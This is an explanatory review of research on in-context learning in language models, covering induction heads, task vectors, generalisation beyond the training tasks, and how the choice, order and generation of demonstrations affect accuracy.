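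In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time a simplified transformer needs to form an induction head grows with the square of the prompt's length.

Other heads appear to carry information about the task as a whole. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified the heads in GPT-J that most affected tasks such as naming a country's capital. These heads attended most to the outputs of the demonstrations, and several did not behave like induction heads on repeated random text. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) also concluded that the two kinds of head are distinct, although their properties are correlated.

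Researchers can extract a task vector, a list of numbers that summarises the demonstrated task, from such activity. Inserting it into the model's computation on a new input can make the model perform the task without any demonstrations. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector acts like a single demonstration formed from a weighted sum of the original ones. They predicted that one vector would therefore fail on mappings too complex for a single example to represent, and confirmed this in language models. Based on their analysis, they also suggested inserting several vectors into a few-shot prompt instead of one.

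If the task-vector account also holds for prompts that contain two tasks, a single vector would blend the demonstrations of both, much as linear attention combines 2x and −x into 0.5x. Separate vectors might avoid this if the model could select the right one for the query.

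## Can demonstrations teach a task unlike anything in the training data?

In the Bayesian account, a model uses demonstrations to update the probability of each task it learned in pretraining. A task that never occurred there starts with a probability of zero, and no number of demonstrations can raise it. Researchers can't easily test whether real language models are limited in this way, because nobody can check trillions of tokens of training text for everything that resembles a test task. Many researchers therefore train small transformers on data they generate themselves, so they know exactly which tasks the training data includes.

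### Training on known functions

The tasks in these experiments are usually mathematical functions. Researchers pick a family, such as the linear functions y = w·x, where w is a list of coefficients. For each training prompt they draw a new w at random, generate pairs of inputs and outputs, and train the model to predict each output from the pairs before it. If M is the model and f the function, training minimises the average of

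[M(x₁, f(x₁), …, xᵢ, f(xᵢ), xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₊₁)]².

Because the function f changes with every prompt, the model has to work it out from the demonstrations each time. The researchers then test the model on demonstrations of functions from a different family.

Garg and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 and found that GPT-2-style transformers could learn new linear functions from demonstrations about as well as least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data. In 2023, Raventós and colleagues found that such models could learn functions with unseen coefficients if they had trained on a large enough set of other coefficients. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz tested transformers on data that differed from the training data. The transformers did better than a simpler kind of neural network, but still did badly when the difference was extreme. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained models on mixtures of function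 families. The models could identify the right family from the demonstrations, but did poorly on functions that combined families and on extreme versions of familiar functions.

### Fitting the nearest familiar function

In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested models on demonstrations from families of functions they hadn't been trained on. They trained three GPT-2-style models from scratch, one only on linear functions of 20 inputs, one only on quadratic functions (which square each input first), and one only on functions computed by small neural networks. Each model had almost no error on new functions from the family it was trained on. On another family, its error approached that of a conventional model from the family it was trained on, fitted to the same demonstrations.

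Suppose the demonstrations are (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), which come from y = x². A learner that can fit only straight lines through the origin will fit y ≈ 2.57x. For x = 4, it will predict about 10.3, while the correct answer is 16. More demonstrations will improve the line, but the learner still won't be able to fit a curve.

The pattern of errors is further evidence that the models work this way. On unfamiliar functions, the models trained on linear and quadratic functions made unusually large errors when the prompt contained exactly 20 demonstrations. Linear regression with 20 unknown coefficients has the same weakness, because 20 examples are just enough to make the fitted function pass through every point, even when a linear function suits the data badly.

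Training on more functions from the same family did not help. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on all three families and tested it on four new kinds of function, including square roots and cubics. This model did about as well as the best single-family model, which was always the one trained on small neural networks. Small neural networks can approximate many shapes, so a model trained on a broad enough family may be able to at least imitate most new functions.

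Wang and colleagues also analysed how the choice between known tasks works in an idealised model. For two training tasks α and β, the ratio of their influence on the answer is

π̃_α / π̃_β = (π_α / π_β) · exp(Ψ_μ + Ψ_w),

where π_α and π_β are the tasks' shares of the training data. Ψ_μ is positive if the inputs in the prompt look more like α's than β's, and Ψ_w is positive if α's rule fits the demonstrated outputs better. This is the Bayesian weighing of tasks again, but it applies even if every candidate is wrong, in which case the model settles on the one that fits least badly.

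### New names for a familiar rule

Large models can learn to use labels such as "Foo" and "Bar", but Pan and colleagues acknowledged that such a model might still be classifying sentiment as before rather than learning a new task. Wang and colleagues tested this idea in small transformers that had to apply a linear function to the input and then look up the label that the prompt attached to the result. After training on a wide enough range of labels, a model could handle labels it had never seen. But when the researchers replaced the linear function with a quadratic one, that model did no better than models trained on fewer labels, so it had learned to use new labels only for a rule it already knew.

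Wang and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, a ready-made language model, on a rule that is very unlikely to appear in text. The rule assigned each word one of ten labels by applying a random linear formula to the numbers Llama uses to represent the word. Accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. The model did much better when the prompt repeated the same ten word-label pairs and it only had to look up the answer. One objection is that any general method would need a great many examples to recover such a formula, because Llama represents each word with 4,096 numbers. Wang and colleagues partly answer this by showing that a GPT-2 model could do the task well after training on it.

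In another test, the model had to give the usual answer spelled backwards. If the task was to give opposites, for example, the correct answer for "hot" was "dloc". Llama-3-8B more often reversed the query instead, which would give "toh". Wang and colleagues interpret this as a preference for the more familiar operation. However, the task also requires the model to do two steps without writing out the first, and models often fail at that even when they can do each step separately.

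### One combination can open up others

A small amount of training on the right material can greatly extend what demonstrations can teach. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, distinguished three levels of generalisation, using multiples of sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x as the basic functions:

- Intra-task: the model trains on some multiples of sin x and must learn another multiple.
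- Intra-problem: the model trains on the basic functions and a few combinations, and must learn other combinations.
- Inter-problem: the model trains on basic functions alone and must learn combinations.

All the models in the comparison had the same amount of training data. The table shows their mean squared error after roughly 20 to 30 demonstrations, on combinations that none of them had trained on.

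| Combinations of this kind in training | Sums | Products | One function inside another |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.058 | 0.031 | 0.032 |
| One | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| Two | not tested | 0.008 | 0.034 |
| Four | not tested | 0.007 | 0.018 |
| Random guessing | 0.139 | 0.046 | 0.063 |

Training on a single sum, sin x with sin 2x, cut the error on other sums by about 96%. Putting one function inside another, as in sin(cos x), was much harder, and including one or two examples in training did not help. Zhang and colleagues conclude that transformers lack inter-problem generalisation. This is slightly too strong, because models trained on no combinations still did better than guessing, and on sums their error was less than half that of guessing.

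Extensive pretraining on text did not remove the limit. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3 on basic functions such as x² and −|x|, the model could not learn from demonstrations to apply one function to the output of another. When the fine-tuning also included a few such combinations, the model could learn other combinations from demonstrations.

The effect was weaker on practical tasks. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2 to call APIs, the interfaces programs use to request services from other software. They trained one version on requests that needed a single tool and another on requests that needed several, excluding the tool combinations used in the test. Adding 16 demonstrations of multi-tool requests raised accuracy on such requests from 24.1% to 26.3% for the first version and from 29.0% to 32.0% for the second. Training on multi-tool requests therefore increased the gain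 from demonstrations by only 0.8 percentage points. Single-tool demonstrations also raised accuracy on multi-tool requests, by 1.3 and 1.7 points, which is a small positive transfer across tasks.

Zhang and colleagues trained translation models from scratch on English and German, then tested them on sentences that mixed the two languages. A model that had learned to translate mixed sentences into German scored 35.7 BLEU when translating them into English, and 37.7 with demonstrations. A model trained only on German-to-English translation scored 33.3, and 34.7 with demonstrations. But on pure German sentences, the German-to-English model did better, scoring 26.7 against 24.4 with demonstrations.

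### How variety in training decides what a model learns

If a model trains on few tasks, it can memorise them all and use the prompt only to recognise which one it has been given. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced how a two-layer transformer comes to memorise or generalise. They trained it on sequences from K random Markov chains, each with ten states, and tested it on sequences from new chains.

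A model can predict the next state in two ways. It can identify which of the K chains produced the sequence and recall that chain's probabilities, which works well even with a short prompt but fails on a new chain. Or it can count what followed earlier occurrences of the current state, which works for any chain. Gibson and colleagues found a separate circuit for each method. The counting circuit is a form of induction head. The recall circuit builds a summary of the whole sequence and uses it to retrieve stored probabilities.

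Two thresholds in K, the number of chains, determine which circuit the model uses. Below the first, the model learns to memorise before it learns to generalise. Between the two, it generalises first and switches to memorising only with further training. This general stage lasts longer as K approaches the second threshold, K₂, roughly in proportion to 1/(K₂ − K)², so halving the distance makes the stage about four times as long. Above K₂, there appear to be too many chains for the model to store, and it continues to generalise. The first threshold depends on which circuit forms faster, an explanation that Nguyen and Nallamala (2025) had already proposed for a similar task in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*.

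People seem to respond to variety in training examples much as transformers do. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) gave 530 people and a set of transformers the same rule-learning task. Changing the diversity of the training examples affected both very similarly.

All the new chains in Gibson and colleagues' tests came from the same random process as the training chains, so the experiment does not show that variety lets a model learn a different kind of task. The kind of variety matters as well as the amount. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) notes that many similar training tasks may produce a specialised solution that works only on new tasks of the same sort. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*,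 found that training data with more extreme cases helped models choose the right task when conditions changed, but made them worse at generalising, especially when data were scarce.

### Full language models on artificial puzzles

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) reports a much larger test of ready-made models, covering GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. The nine tasks used artificial data, so the models could not rely on the meaning of the text. Eight tasks had yes-or-no answers, such as whether a string of digits had an even number of zeros, whether a string contained "abcabb", or whether a series of moves led out of a maze. The ninth required the model to calculate the balance in a vending machine.

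The prompts contained between 0 and 100 demonstrations, and each model made 1.89 million predictions. In the main tests, the demonstrations and their order stayed the same from query to query. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the items, so a model that had learned the rule should score about 95%. The instructions also varied, and in some prompts they were random words. Each task had five test sets, ranging from data like the demonstrations to data from a very different distribution.

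Accuracy generally rose with more demonstrations and peaked at 50 to 100, far more than most few-shot prompts contain. With enough demonstrations, instructions made of random words worked almost as well as real ones. We would expect this if the models were learning from the examples, because a fixed instruction matters less as examples are added.

The results were uneven, however. Averaged over the four models, the best prompt reached 94% accuracy at finding "abcabb" but only 63% at checking a route through a maze, although a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states can do either task. On the vending-machine calculation, the best average was 16%. Accuracy also fell as the test data became less like the demonstrations. On average, it fell fastest for prompts with a chain of thought, though this varied widely.

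De Wynter judges these results against a formal definition of learning. A learner f has learned a task if, for a data set E drawn from any distribution over the possible inputs,

Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where ε and δ are both below one half. The definition does not say where the learner must store what it has learned, so a language model with demonstrations in its prompt qualifies as a learner. The paper therefore concludes that in-context learning is learning, but a weak form of it, because accuracy depends on the distribution of the examples and differs greatly between similar tasks.

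That conclusion depends partly on a strict definition. The standard version of this theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, so a drop in accuracy on different data would not count against a learner. The differences between similar tasks would still count. De Wynter also reports that simple conventional methods beat the language models' best average on three of the five tasks where they were compared, but the conventional methods had 2,000 training examples and the language models had at most 100. The study also excluded reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better.

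### Unfamiliar instructions and composed tasks

In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (October 2026), Tong, Zeng and Zhang separated two ways a prompt can be new. The task may be familiar but the instruction unfamiliar, or the task itself may be absent from pretraining. They call an instruction unsupported if pretraining never paired it with the intended task. For example, speakers of Indian English may use "revert" to mean "reply", while a model trained on a lot of computer code may associate it only with undoing a change.

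For one unsupported instruction used consistently, they derive the bound

|M(y | z) − p(y | x, t\*)| ≤ βe^(−αN) + ε_N.

M(y | z) is the probability the model gives answer y after prompt z, and p(y | x, t\*) is the probability it should give y when the right task, t\*, is known. N is the number of demonstrations, and α measures how well each one separates the right task from the closest alternative. The constant β includes the effect of the misleading instruction, and ε_N is the gap between the real model and an ideal predictor.

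The effect of a fixed instruction does not grow as demonstrations are added, so enough demonstrations can outweigh it. Suppose an instruction makes the wrong task 1,000 times as probable as the right one, and each demonstration is four times as probable under the right task as under the wrong one. After five demonstrations, the right task is slightly more probable, since 4⁵ = 1,024. But if each demonstration also has a misleading label that favours the wrong task by a factor of five, adding demonstrations makes the right task less probable.

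Tong and colleagues tested this contrast on Qwen3-235B with sums in which another symbol replaced the plus sign. When the symbol was always ×, the probability of the correct digits stabilized as demonstrations accumulated. When it varied between ×, / and −, the probability kept fluctuating, even with close to 50 demonstrations. The test used only one query, so it illustrates the theory but is weak evidence for it.

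A task that is itself absent from pretraining still has zero probability in this theory. The way round the problem is to split it into familiar steps. If step k has its own constants α_k, β_k and ε_k, the total error is at most

Σₖ [β_k e^(−α_k N) + ε_k],

so a single unfamiliar step can spoil the whole. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on six-digit addition and other simple operations, then asked it to add seven-digit numbers. To add 1,234,567 and 7,654,321, one can first add 123,456 and 765,432, multiply the result by ten, and then add 7 + 1. The model was more stable with a plan made of steps it had practised. With a plan that itself included unpractised seven-digit additions, it did worse than when it answered directly.

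These guarantees are weaker than they look. The proof assumes that a model's response changes smoothly between familiar and unfamiliar instructions, because training data cannot determine how the model will respond to an instruction it never saw with that task. The bound is useful only if ε_N is small, which the theory does not establish for large models in general. The researchers also supplied the plan for the composed task, so the model did not have to discover the steps.

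### Tables with many columns

Learning a rule from rows of numbers is routine for conventional statistical methods but difficult for language models. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 labelled rows from a table and asked it to classify more rows in a single pass, without tools.

The researchers first checked whether the model had already memorized the datasets. They removed every row of one class from the prompt and asked the model to classify the removed rows. A method that learns only from the prompt can't predict a class that isn't there, so it should score zero. The model recovered the original labels almost perfectly on two famous datasets of iris flowers and breast cancer cases. The researchers excluded datasets memorized this well from any test where memory could be mistaken for learning.

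They then changed the number of columns by replacing the original columns with random mixtures of them. On 11 benchmark tables, Claude's accuracy fell as columns were added, while eight conventional methods stayed level or improved. With 16 or more columns, Claude mostly did no better than always choosing the most common class. The trend was noisy, with a correlation of only −0.21, but Claude's accuracy also dropped quickly in a cleaner test. That test expanded artificial two-column tables to as many as 64 columns without adding information or making the task harder for a conventional method.

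The evidence did not support other explanations. The model could find and copy the right column among 60, so it could read the table. Rounding the numbers or asking for fewer predictions at a time made no difference. With two columns, about 91% of its predictions matched those of simple methods that rely on nearby examples. With more columns, none of 252 versions of conventional methods agreed with it on more than 64.8% of predictions, so the cause of the failure is still unknown.

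Some transformers can do this kind of task. TabPFN, a transformer built for tables, also learns from rows in its prompt, and Garnelo and Czarnecki note that such models excel where Claude failed. (Garnelo's employer, Fundamental Technologies, develops one.) Even these models sometimes do better with fewer columns. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that selecting the most useful columns cut TabPFN's error by 30% to 67% on genomics, mass-spectrometry and text data, though it slightly raised the error on three of four molecular and image datasets. The contrast with Claude suggests that training on the right kind of task matters a great deal, but TabPFN and Claude also differ in design, which may explain part of the gap.

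### Do small models say anything about large ones?

A transformer trained only on sine waves differs greatly from a model trained on much of the world's writing. Text contains an enormous variety of tasks, so a large model may be more like the transformer trained on small neural networks, which could imitate most new functions, than the one trained only on straight lines. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) gives another reason for caution, since it describes in-context learning as a mixture of algorithms and argues that general claims about it may not hold in every setting.

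Some findings seem to apply to both small transformers and models trained on ordinary text. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) looked in real pretraining text for phrases that follow the same pattern within a passage, such as several basketball players each followed by their position. It found that the diversity of these patterns was crucial for acquiring in-context learning, much as the diversity of functions or Markov chains is for small transformers. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu et al. (2025) used patterns that require no prior knowledge to test models trained on ordinary text. The models went beyond memorising their training data, but did not behave as if they were running a general symbolic algorithm.

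The stronger claim, that large models can only choose among tasks like those in their training data, is difficult to refute. Kossen and colleagues found that language models could identify who wrote private messages that the models could not have seen in training. Wang and colleagues reply that the training text may have included other tasks about identifying authors. They may be right, but the same reply could be made about almost any success, because no one has a complete list of the tasks in the text or an agreed measure of how similar two tasks are. The claim can be refuted for small transformers, because researchers choose their training tasks.

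The small models are therefore better evidence about causes than about how often large models will fail. They show that a model can learn a new function from demonstrations yet still be limited to the family of functions it was trained on, and that training on more functions from that family does not necessarily help. The failures of Llama-3-8B and Claude Opus 4.6 show that large models have limits too, at least when they answer without tools. If a task falls outside those limits, adding demonstrations may help less than splitting the task into familiar steps, letting the model run conventional software, or updating its weights on the examples.

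## What makes a demonstration useful, and when does a correct one mislead?

Demonstrations can lower accuracy even when they show the right task and all their answers are correct. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, tested three small models on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems. One prompt only asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the other also contained three worked solutions with correct final answers. Adding the solutions raised Gemma-4 E4B's accuracy from 67.7% to 77.9%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 83.2% to 79.8% and Ministral-3 8B's from 87.5% to 68.1%.

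### Correctness and usefulness

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, define the two properties separately. A demonstration (xᵢ, yᵢ) is correct if yᵢ is the right answer to xᵢ. Its usefulness, which they call utility, is the amount by which the error rate rises when someone deletes it from the prompt:

U(i) = R(D without i) − R(D).

A demonstration's utility is how much it lowers R, the model's error rate on a stated set of queries. If the error rate is 12% with the demonstration and 15% without it, the utility is 3 percentage points. If the error rate without it is only 10%, the utility is −2 points and the demonstration does harm. Anyone can check whether a demonstration is correct by looking at it alone, but its usefulness also depends on the model, the other demonstrations and the queries.

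Qiu and colleagues changed the inputs of demonstrations but kept the answers correct. In one demonstration, the sentence "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" had the label "positive". They changed "can" to "can't" and the label to "negative". In logic problems they added irrelevant facts and shuffled the premises, and in maths problems they added irrelevant numbers, such as the weight of some marbles that the model has to count. The answers to the logic and maths problems stayed the same.

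The edited film review could mislead a model that gives more weight to "wonderful" than to "can't". The model would then treat the review as a positive sentence with a negative label, much like the examples in the experiments with flipped labels. Qiu and colleagues suggest that after many such examples, a model may treat the reversal as part of the task and apply it to ordinary reviews.

### Reviews, logic and mathematics

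They tested 15 models on ordinary film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset, using 32 demonstrations and averaging over 100 random runs. The models could answer only "positive" or "negative", so badly formed answers cannot explain the results. The table shows accuracy in per cent for eight of the models. In the last column, neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" replaced all the reviews in the demonstrations.

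| Model | Zero-shot | Ordinary reviews | Half edited | All edited | Neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-2 70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.0 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| Gemma-4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
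| Gemma-4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 92.0 | 100.0 |

When all the demonstrations were edited, 12 of the 15 models fell below their zero-shot accuracy. Five fell by less than one point, which means little because the zero-shot scores suggest the test had only 110 sentences. The other seven fell by between 5 and 40 points. Llama-3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B stayed at 100%, and Qwen2.5 3B stayed above its low zero-shot score. Most models lost little accuracy until at least three quarters of the demonstrations were edited.

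For most models, the neutral facts did less harm than the edited reviews, even though the reviews were correctly labelled and a neutral fact has no correct sentiment label. The edited reviews must therefore have misled the models in a more specific way than by distracting them from the task. Llama-2 7B is a partial exception, because the neutral facts alone lowered its score by over 14 points.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the same prompts with edited reviews as the queries. This time, the ordinary demonstrations hurt performance. Qwen2.5 32B scored 79.1% with no demonstrations, 37.3% with ordinary ones and 99.2% with edited ones. But matching the demonstrations to the queries did not help every model. Gemma-4 2B and Qwen3.5 2B did worse with edited demonstrations than with ordinary ones, scoring only 28.8% and 15.8%.

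On logic problems from the ProverQA dataset, models usually still did better with demonstrations edited to contain distractions than with none. Each prompt contained eight demonstrations with their reasoning. On the hardest problems, Qwen2.5 14B scored 56.5% zero-shot, 74.5% with ordinary demonstrations and 67.6% when all eight contained distractions. Three of the 12 models scored below zero-shot with the edited demonstrations on these problems, but none did on the easier ones. Two of the three had already fallen below zero-shot with ordinary demonstrations (Gemma-4 31B from 87.3% to 85.9%, and Qwen3.5 9B from 73.3% to 71.5%), so the editing was not the main cause of their decline.

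For the maths problems, three Llama-2 models each received 16 demonstrations. On complex problems, irrelevant numbers in the demonstrations lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the 13B and 70B models lost no accuracy. On simple problems the 70B model lost 6.4 points, so size did not reliably protect a model. The full maths results include no zero-shot scores, so they don't show whether the edited demonstrations were worse than none.

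#### From a set of demonstrations to a single one

These experiments replace demonstrations, whereas the definition of utility involves deleting them. A replacement can lower accuracy simply because the prompt has lost a better example. Qiu and colleagues connect the two with an approximate formula for the utility of one edited demonstration:

U ≈ −[w(1 − m) / (1 − w)] · dR/dm.

Here w is the weight the model gives this demonstration, m is the total weight it gives all edited demonstrations, and dR/dm is how fast the error rate rises with m. Suppose Llama-2 7B weighs 32 demonstrations equally and 24 of them are edited, so w = 1/32 and m = 0.75. Its error rate rises from 5.0% with half the demonstrations edited to 43.1% with all of them edited, which is about 76 percentage points per unit of m. The formula gives each edited demonstration a utility of about −0.6 percentage points. If the queries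 contained similar negations, the error rate would fall as m rose, and the same demonstration would have positive utility.

Real models do not weight all demonstrations equally, and which ones have the most influence varies by model. With 28 edited demonstrations, Llama-2 7B scored 58.1% when they were nearest the query and 72.9% when they were placed randomly. Llama-3.1 8B had the opposite weakness, scoring 83.4% when 24 edited demonstrations came first and 97.1% when they came last. Some of these gaps may be noise, since two runs with 24 randomly placed edits gave Llama-2 7B scores of 80.3% and 88.2%.

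### Similarity to the query

Someone with a pool of labelled examples would ideally choose the set that makes the right answer most probable. This is impossible in practice because the right answer is unknown and there are too many sets to try. A pool of 16 examples contains 1,820 sets of four, and each set can appear in 24 orders. Selection methods therefore rely on properties that are easier to measure.

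The best-known property that makes a demonstration useful is similarity to the query. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, proposed choosing the examples closest in meaning to each query rather than at random. A program turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the examples whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the query's. An older method, BM25, instead counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones.

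Choosing demonstrations similar to the query still works very well for classification. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Edit Once*, tested this on Banking77, which sorts bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request. Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.3% with one random demonstration and 88.6% with the one closest in meaning to the query. This is probably because the most similar message often has the same label as the query, so the model can copy that label. A random demonstration shows only one of the 77 labels, usually the wrong one.

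Selecting demonstrations by similarity helps less when surface meaning is a poor guide to the answer. According to *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026), it works no better than random selection when strings of meaningless characters replace the factual words in the examples. Part of its usual benefit comes from showing the model inputs it already knows something about.

On reasoning problems, similar examples can be a bad choice. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of examples, averaging results over five models: the training questions most similar to each query, the least similar ones, and an unselected set. The similar examples did best on Banking77. On geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, they consistently did worse than at least one of the other two sets. Chung and colleagues attribute this to questions that look alike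 but need different methods. For example, one problem about a triangle in a circle may need an area formula, while another may need a theorem about angles. A close match may also lead a reasoning model to copy a solution that doesn't fit.

Similarity also can't filter out misleading demonstrations like those in Qiu and colleagues' experiment. Their edited reviews had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to the originals, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. When BM25 retrieved eight examples for a query, 93% of them were the same whether the pool contained the originals or the edited versions.

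### Asking the model which examples help

Other methods use a language model's own behaviour to judge the examples. In *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021) trained a small retriever, a program that searches a pool of examples for ones that help. They scored each candidate with a language model, in effect measuring how probable the right answer to a training question becomes once the candidate is in the prompt. The retriever learned to predict which candidates score well, so it could choose examples for new queries without knowing their answers. The method substantially improved results on three difficult tasks.

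In 2023 Nguyen and Wong proposed measuring the influence of each demonstration, which is close to utility as Qiu and colleagues define it. The model answers the same labelled questions with many sets of demonstrations. A demonstration's influence is the model's average accuracy with prompts that contain it minus its average accuracy with prompts that don't. If these averages are 72% and 68%, the influence is 4 percentage points. The method measures usefulness directly, but it needs labelled questions and many runs. Averaging over many prompts can also hide the fact that a demonstration helps when combined with some demonstrations and hurts when combined with others. Roboticists can apply the same idea by choosing demonstrations according to whether the robot then succeeds.

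Peng and colleagues proposed a way to choose demonstrations without labelled test questions in 2024. Their method first finds 30 examples similar to the query, then keeps those that make the query's text most predictable to the model, as measured by conditional entropy. The idea is that a model handles a query better if the demonstrations have prepared it for that kind of text.

Wen and colleagues compared several of these methods on four newer models. The table gives accuracy in per cent with four demonstrations on TREC, a task of sorting questions by the kind of answer they need.

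| Model | Random | Similar meaning | Shared words (BM25) | Conditional entropy | Trained editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.5 | 80.4 | 84.4 | 65.6 | 87.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1 | 71.4 | 70.6 | 74.0 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 84.0 | 86.6 | 83.4 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.5 | 89.4 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 92.4 |

Every method was much better than random choice. Conditional entropy did slightly better than plain similarity for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, but almost 15 points worse for Qwen2.5-7B. So a score that comes from a model is not necessarily a good guide to what helps that model.

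The last column is Wen and colleagues' own method. A small language model takes a set of demonstrations chosen by another method and can keep it, delete one demonstration or swap one for another candidate. They trained this editor by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when a larger model answered correctly with the resulting set. With a single demonstration, average accuracy over three classification tasks and four models was 88.1%, compared with 81.2% for selection by similarity alone.

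Using the right answers to choose the best possible edit for each question raised accuracy on TREC with four demonstrations by 16.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 26.0 for Llama-3-8B. These figures exaggerate what a good selector could gain. With the usual pool of 16 candidates, the model gets 53 attempts at each question, one for each permitted action, so some of its right answers will be luck. Random edits brought almost no gain on average.

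*Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) notes that training selectors takes a lot of resources and that they usually need retraining for each new task or model. Wen and colleagues' editor is a partial exception because it also worked with models not used in its training.

### Diversity, coverage and balance

Choosing each demonstration separately can produce a poor set. The four examples closest to a query may be near copies of one another, so the other three add little to the first. Several methods from 2022 and 2023 therefore select varied examples, or a set that together covers the different parts of the query. The star-and-hash test showed that covering every part is not always enough.

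A set can also have too many examples of one label. He, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Effect of Examples on In-Context Learning*, worked out the effect for an idealised model that sorts inputs into two classes. It answers "positive" when

N(x) > (n₋ + 1) / (n₊ + 1),

where N(x) is how many times better the input fits the positive class than the negative one, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative demonstrations. With four of each, the threshold is 1, and the model picks the class that fits better. With seven positive demonstrations and one negative, the threshold is 2/8, or 0.25. The model then answers "positive" even if the input fits the negative class three times better. Accuracy suffers on whichever class has fewer demonstrations.

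The bias can also go the other way. He and colleagues trained a model on prompts in which exactly half the labels were positive, then tested it on prompts with only positive demonstrations. It firmly answered "negative", apparently because it had learned that the labels should balance out. The direction of the bias thus depends on the model's training data, so a balanced set is safer if nothing is known about the model.

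### Order

The same demonstrations can be useful in one order and useless in another. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* that reordering a few examples could lower accuracy from near the best known results to chance. Larger models had the problem too, and it was not limited to a particular set of examples. An order that worked well for one model did not reliably work well for another.

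"Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them" proposes a way to find good orders for the demonstrations without more labelled data. The language model writes test inputs and then labels them under each order. If nearly all the labels under an order are the same (low entropy), that order has probably biased the model.

More recent work confirms that the order of demonstrations matters. *Order Matters* (2025) compares changing the order with changing the examples. It reports that strong examples often give weak results in a bad order, and that it is hard to find an order that works well in every case. Long prompts reduce the problem in classification but not in reasoning. When Chung and colleagues shuffled the same demonstrations five times, accuracy varied little between orders on classification tasks, but on reasoning tasks it varied more as they added worked solutions.

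Chung and colleagues suggest that worked solutions should follow one another smoothly, like the chapters of a textbook. They turn each solution into an embedding eᵢ, so that the prompt traces a path through space, and measure how sharply the path turns at each point:

θᵢ = arccos[ (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁)·(eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ) / (‖eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁‖ ‖eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ‖) ].

The angle is 0° if the path continues straight and 180° if it doubles back. Across three kinds of maths problem, orders with a larger total angle tended to have lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.55.

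One experiment tested whether smoothness was the cause by comparing smooth orders of the same examples with orders that had sharp turns, keeping related examples close together in both. The smooth order did better in all 16 comparisons, across two models, two tasks and four prompt lengths, by 0.2 to 7.7 points. Smooth ordering had less of an advantage over the original order, which had not been chosen for either property. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on geometry from 76.0% to 81.2% with 16 examples, but made little difference on number theory. Smooth ordering may help more by avoiding very bad orders than by finding exceptionally good ones.

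### Demonstrations written for the query

If the pool contains no suitable example, a language model can write one. In *GRAD*, Gabouj, Charaf and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this for each query. One query was to find the total price of a $40 sandwich and another that costs three times as much. A similarity search found two problems about restaurant bills, one involving a half-price dinner. These shared the query's topic but not its method, and the answering model divided by three and gave $53.33. The trained generator instead wrote short problems that used the query's method, about a coffee and a cake at three times the price, and about a notebook and some pencils. With these, the model correctly answered $160.

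The generator learned by reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = 1/(1 + L) + A + n/2.

L is small when the answering model assigns the correct answer a high probability, A is 1 for a correct and complete answer and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of demonstrations. The last term is zero if n exceeds four. Both the generated and the retrieved demonstrations had to fit in about 300 tokens. Four demonstrations add 2 points to the reward and a correct answer adds 1, so the reward pushes the generator strongly towards several short examples, whether or not they are the most useful.

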